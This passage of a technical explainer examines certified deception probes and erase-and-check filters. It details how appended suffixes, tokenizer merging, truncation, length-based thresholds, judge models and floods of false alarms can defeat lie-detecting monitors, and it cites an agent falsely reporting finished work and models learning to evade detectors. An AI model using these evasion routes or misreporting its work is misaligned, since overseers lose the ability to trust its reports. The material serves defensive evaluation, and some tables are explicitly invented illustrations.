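A classifier that catches 70 of 100 lies is guaranteed to keep catching those 70 after any permitted addition. It may also flag some of the other 30, since added text can raise a score, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. A classifier that never flags anything also satisfies the definition of robustness, because there are no flags for added text to remove.

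The same limit applies to the 92% that Kumar and colleagues certified with Llama 2 as the filter. They describe the method as ineffective for the remaining 8%. They measured the 92% on 520 harmful requests from one public collection, so another collection could give a different figure.

Carlini and colleagues point out that many robustness proofs cover only a specific set of examples. A proof by construction is stronger in this respect, because it guarantees that flagged answers stay flagged even when the answers are new. It does not guarantee that the classifier will flag a new lie in the first place, which has to be tested empirically.

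An attacker who can choose between lies may not need a suffix. If the classifier misses each lie with an independent probability of 30%, an attacker who tries ten different lies has a 97% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The real chance would be lower if the classifier tended to catch all lies on the same subject.

Suppose the alternative is an ordinary classifier that catches 90% of lies without a suffix and 60% of lies with one. It catches more lies overall than the guaranteed classifier unless more than two-thirds of lies have a suffix. But the 60% figure applies only to known suffixes. If an attacker found suffixes that always worked, the guaranteed classifier would catch more lies once more than about 22% of them had one.

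Carlini and colleagues accept that when attacks are very unlikely and errors do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much. The best argument for the guaranteed classifier is that its 70% figure doesn't depend on guessing how good the attacker's suffixes are.

### Honest answers that someone makes look dishonest

The guarantee prevents a suffix from removing the flag on a lie, but a suffix can still cause an honest answer to be flagged. Suppose a maximum-pooled probe has a threshold of 0.5, and the highest token score in "The capital is Canberra" is 0.3. If someone appends "I made that up to fool you", which contains a token that scores 0.8, the whole text scores 0.8 and the probe flags the honest answer.

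Kumar and colleagues don't certify against the equivalent attack that makes safe requests look harmful. They argue that users have little reason to do this to their own requests, since the model would then refuse them.

The argument is weaker for deception, because the person who adds the text may not want the answer to pass as honest. A competitor might want an honest model to be flagged as dishonest, and someone with a lie to hide might want to cause so many false alarms that the lie goes unnoticed.

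Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, 100 of them lies, and uses a classifier with 70% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier flags 70 lies and 999 honest answers. Reviewers who check 1,000 of the flagged answers at random will find about 65 of the lies. If an attacker causes false alarms on another 10,000 honest answers, the classifier still flags all 70 lies, as the proof guarantees, but reviewers who check 1,000 flagged answers will find only about six of them.

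Herzog and colleagues warn that monotonicity doesn't prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading training examples. Adding malicious features to harmless apps could make those features less useful as evidence when developers retrain the detector. The researchers tested monthly retraining on malware that an attacker had tried to disguise, and MalSets kept its F1 score of 38.4, but they left retraining on altered harmless apps for future work.

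A defender who knows where the model's answer ends can ignore everything after that point, which prevents outsiders from triggering false alarms. This doesn't help with text the model writes itself. A monotone classifier also can't remove its flag when a model retracts a lie, even if the answer as a whole is no longer deceptive.

### Where the software can differ from the proof

**Token merging.** The proof for maximum pooling assumes that a suffix doesn't change the answer's tokens. *TokTier* (2026), a paper about converting text to tokens efficiently, shows how this assumption can fail. Modern tokenizers often split text into short pieces and encode each piece separately, and appended characters can move the boundary between pieces. In the tokenizer of Llama 3.1 8B, "pipe" and "line" are two tokens when encoded separately, but "pipeline" is one.

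Suppose an agent that has done no work reports, "I repaired the pipe", with no full stop. The probe's scores for the four words are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. Someone appends "line.", and the last word becomes "pipeline", which scores 0.3. If the full stop also scores low, the maximum falls from 0.9 to 0.4, although the report is still a lie.

The developer can prevent this by keeping the tokens the model generated and encoding any added text separately. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only lies whose highest-scoring token the addition leaves unchanged.

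Erase-and-check can fail in the same way. Erasing the token "pipeline" also removes "pipe", so the procedure never tests the original report. Kumar and colleagues assume that an attacker adds tokens to a sequence of tokens, whereas a real attacker usually adds characters. Erasing one character at a time would fix the problem but require more checks. If tokens average four characters, covering a 20-token suffix takes 81 checks instead of 21.

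Many classifiers accept only a limited amount of text and truncate the rest. Suppose the software keeps the last 512 tokens, and a 100-token answer makes a false claim in its first 30. A suffix of 442 tokens pushes the whole claim out of the window, so the classifier takes a maximum over text that no longer contains it.

Keeping only the first 512 tokens protects a short answer from a long suffix, but a lie that follows a long honest opening may fall outside that window. A better fix is to divide the text into fixed blocks counted from the beginning, score each block and take the highest score. In a left-to-right model, appended text can then only extend the last block or create new ones. Flagging every text that exceeds the limit would also preserve the guarantee, but would cause more false alarms.

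A monotone score doesn't guarantee a monotone verdict if the threshold rises with answer length. Maximum pooling produces more false alarms on long answers, so a developer might set the threshold at 0.80 for answers of up to 100 tokens and 0.95 for longer ones. An 80-token lie with a maximum of 0.90 would then be flagged. If someone added 30 neutral tokens, the lie would pass, because its maximum would still be 0.90 but the higher threshold would apply.

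A company might instead have a judge model review every flag and dismiss the ones it classifies as mistaken. This could remove many false alarms, but a suffix that makes the judge dismiss a correct flag would hide a lie that the probe had caught. The guarantee applies to the probe's flag, not to the system's final decision.

Developers can detect some of these problems by comparing the scores of an answer's original tokens before and after appending text. In a left-to-right model, any difference larger than rounding error means the software doesn't match the proof. They also have to compare the final verdicts, since token scores alone wouldn't reveal a changing threshold or a judge that dismisses flags.

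### The price of repeated checks

The false-alarm rate of erase-and-check depends on how much the errors of its checks overlap. The table shows the range for 21 checks that each wrongly flag 1% of honest answers.

| How the errors overlap | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|
| The same answers fail every check | 1% |
| The checks fail independently | 1 − 0.99²¹ = 19% |
| No answer fails more than one check | 21% |

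Successive checks share most of their text, so their errors should overlap a good deal. Results from Kumar and colleagues fit this expectation. When they defended against a block of tokens inserted anywhere in a request, their fine-tuned DistilBERT filter flagged none of 120 safe requests without erasure and two (1.7%) with erasures of up to 10 tokens. The rate stayed at 1.7% for 20 and 30 tokens, despite the additional checks. Training the filter on shortened safe requests probably helped. Llama 2, which had no such training, lost accuracy faster as the number of checks increased.

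The checks also take time. When the attacker could scatter tokens throughout the request, the average time per request rose from 0.01 seconds with no erasure to 28 seconds with up to six erased tokens.

A defender can use a stricter filter to reduce false alarms. To keep the overall rate at 1% with 21 independent checks, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. But a stricter filter also catches fewer lies, so the guarantee covers fewer of them. The defender therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate and the share of lies caught at the same threshold, and run the complete procedure on the honest answers.

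### Tests that cannot fail

Suppose a classifier uses only the user's question and ignores the answer. If a tester adds polite closings to 100 answers, no verdict can change, so the attack success rate will be 0%. This kind of test is circular because the tester changes only text that the classifier ignores. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the classifier detects lies.

A proof can also rule out failure, but its premises are explicit, so anyone can check whether they hold in a particular system. A test that the classifier could not have failed is not independent evidence that the classifier is robust or that its features capture deception.

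Circularity is harder to notice when the same attacks shape both the classifier and the test. Gimenez and colleagues examined attacked programs and kept only the features that the attacks never lowered. Three types of classifier trained on those features, including two without a monotone score, resisted every test attack. The examples used to choose the features and the attacks used in the test seem to come from the same software package. If so, the perfect scores are weak evidence that the classifiers would resist attacks that work differently.

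A tester can look for circularity by recording how many changes reach the classifier. If no score moves even in the last decimal place, the changes probably affect only text that the classifier ignores. Unchanged scores are sometimes legitimate, since maximum pooling ignores weak additions. For MalSets, a median of 67% of the available code fragments did not change the score at all. But a test using only such fragments would reveal little, so the report should give the share of pairs whose score changed.

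The tester can also run the same pairs on a classifier that should fail. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model without the defence, and validating new attacks on deliberately broken models. A mean-pooled probe with the same weights is a suitable comparison for a maximum-pooled probe. If the suffixes don't stop the mean-pooled probe from detecting lies either, they may be too weak.

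Another check is to let the attack exceed the permitted changes until the verdict should flip. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack with no limits should always succeed, because it can replace the input with a real example of the other class. For a deception classifier, this means replacing the lie with an honest answer, as in a contrast pair. A classifier that gives the same verdict to both isn't using the difference between them.

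These invented results come from 100 lies, each tested with one suffix, and an honest answer to each of the same questions.

| Classifier | Lies caught without a suffix | Caught lies that a suffix hid | Caught lies whose score changed | Lie and honest answer both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-pooled probe | 70 | 0 | 31 | 66 |
| Mean-pooled probe, same weights | 78 | 52 | 78 | 73 |
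| Classifier that uses only the question | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum-pooled probe and the question-only classifier both have an attack success rate of 0%, but they differ in the other columns. The suffixes changed 31 of the maximum-pooled probe's scores and hid 52 lies from the mean-pooled probe, so they could affect a classifier that reads the answer. The question-only classifier gives both answers to a question the same verdict, so it always gets one of them wrong.

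### What zero failures show

If a test could have failed but didn't, the result still leaves room for failures. Suppose a suffix hides a caught lie with probability *p*. The probability of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 0 failures in 100 tests, the bound is about 3%. A bound of 1% requires about 300 tests without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

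The perfect scores that Gimenez and colleagues report rest on 200 malware samples per classifier, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%. That bound applies only to similar samples under the same eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, so it doesn't cover an attacker who spends an hour. The DistilBERT filter that detected all 120 harmful test requests could likewise miss up to about 2.5% of similar requests. The certified 100% is the filter's measured recall, so it has the same uncertainty.

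The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. A tester who adds ten suffixes to each of ten lies has 100 pairs but only ten different lies. If the classifier fails on only one kind of lie, whichever suffix is added, and the sample happens to contain none of that kind, all 100 pairs will pass.

Above all, the bound applies to pairs from one generator, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will probably look perfect. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens. If one in a billion of them hid a particular lie, an attacker would still have about 10⁸⁵ to choose from.

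### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Carlini and colleagues consider tests with adaptive attackers the most important part of any evaluation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. Existing attacks may fail against a new defence only because they were built for older ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore assume the attacker knows the full design, and they regard resistance to attackers who don't know about the defence as a bare minimum.

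Even researchers who try to meet this standard often fall short. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. They found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

A faster version of erase-and-check runs only a random 30% of the checks. Kumar and colleagues optimised their attacks against the DistilBERT filter alone, so an attacker who also accounted for the random choice of checks might do better.

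Herzog and colleagues adapted their strongest attack to MalSets. Because MalSets uses maximum pooling, they could calculate exactly how much each code fragment would change the score, which let the attack rank all the fragments efficiently. The attack still hid nothing, as the proof implies.

If a classifier has a valid proof, a sensible attacker stops looking for better suffixes and attacks the proof's premises. They might reword the lie, choose one that the classifier already misses, exploit the input limit or overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms. An adaptive test should try all of these, even though some fall outside the formal threat model, because the company needs to know whether its service prevents them. If developers train a language model against a detector, the model may learn to evade it.

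### What a sound claim should state

Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim needs a threat model to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. "Robust to adversarial suffixes" is too vague, because a critic and a developer can disagree about whether a given failure counts. The table uses invented figures to show what a developer could state instead for a maximum-pooled probe.

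| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Anyone may append text of any length to a finished answer. Nobody may alter the prompt or the answer. |
| Attacker's knowledge | The attacker knows the probe's design and weights. |
| Direction of the guarantee | A flagged answer stays flagged. Honest answers have no guarantee. |
| Recall without added text | The probe catches 700 of 1,000 lies, which contradict what the model says when questioned without pressure. |
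| False alarms | The complete system flags 1% of honest answers, and 3% of those with ordinary closings. |
| Conditions on the software | The system keeps the original tokens, reads the whole text and uses one fixed threshold. No later step can remove a flag. |
| Test results | With one suffix per lie, none of the 700 caught lies passed. The same suffixes hid 310 lies from a mean-pooled probe. |
| Version | The claim covers one version of the language model, tokenizer and probe. |

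A single flagged answer that passes after someone appends text would refute this guarantee. The recall and false-alarm figures need a different check, on new lies and honest answers from the service where the company plans to use the probe.
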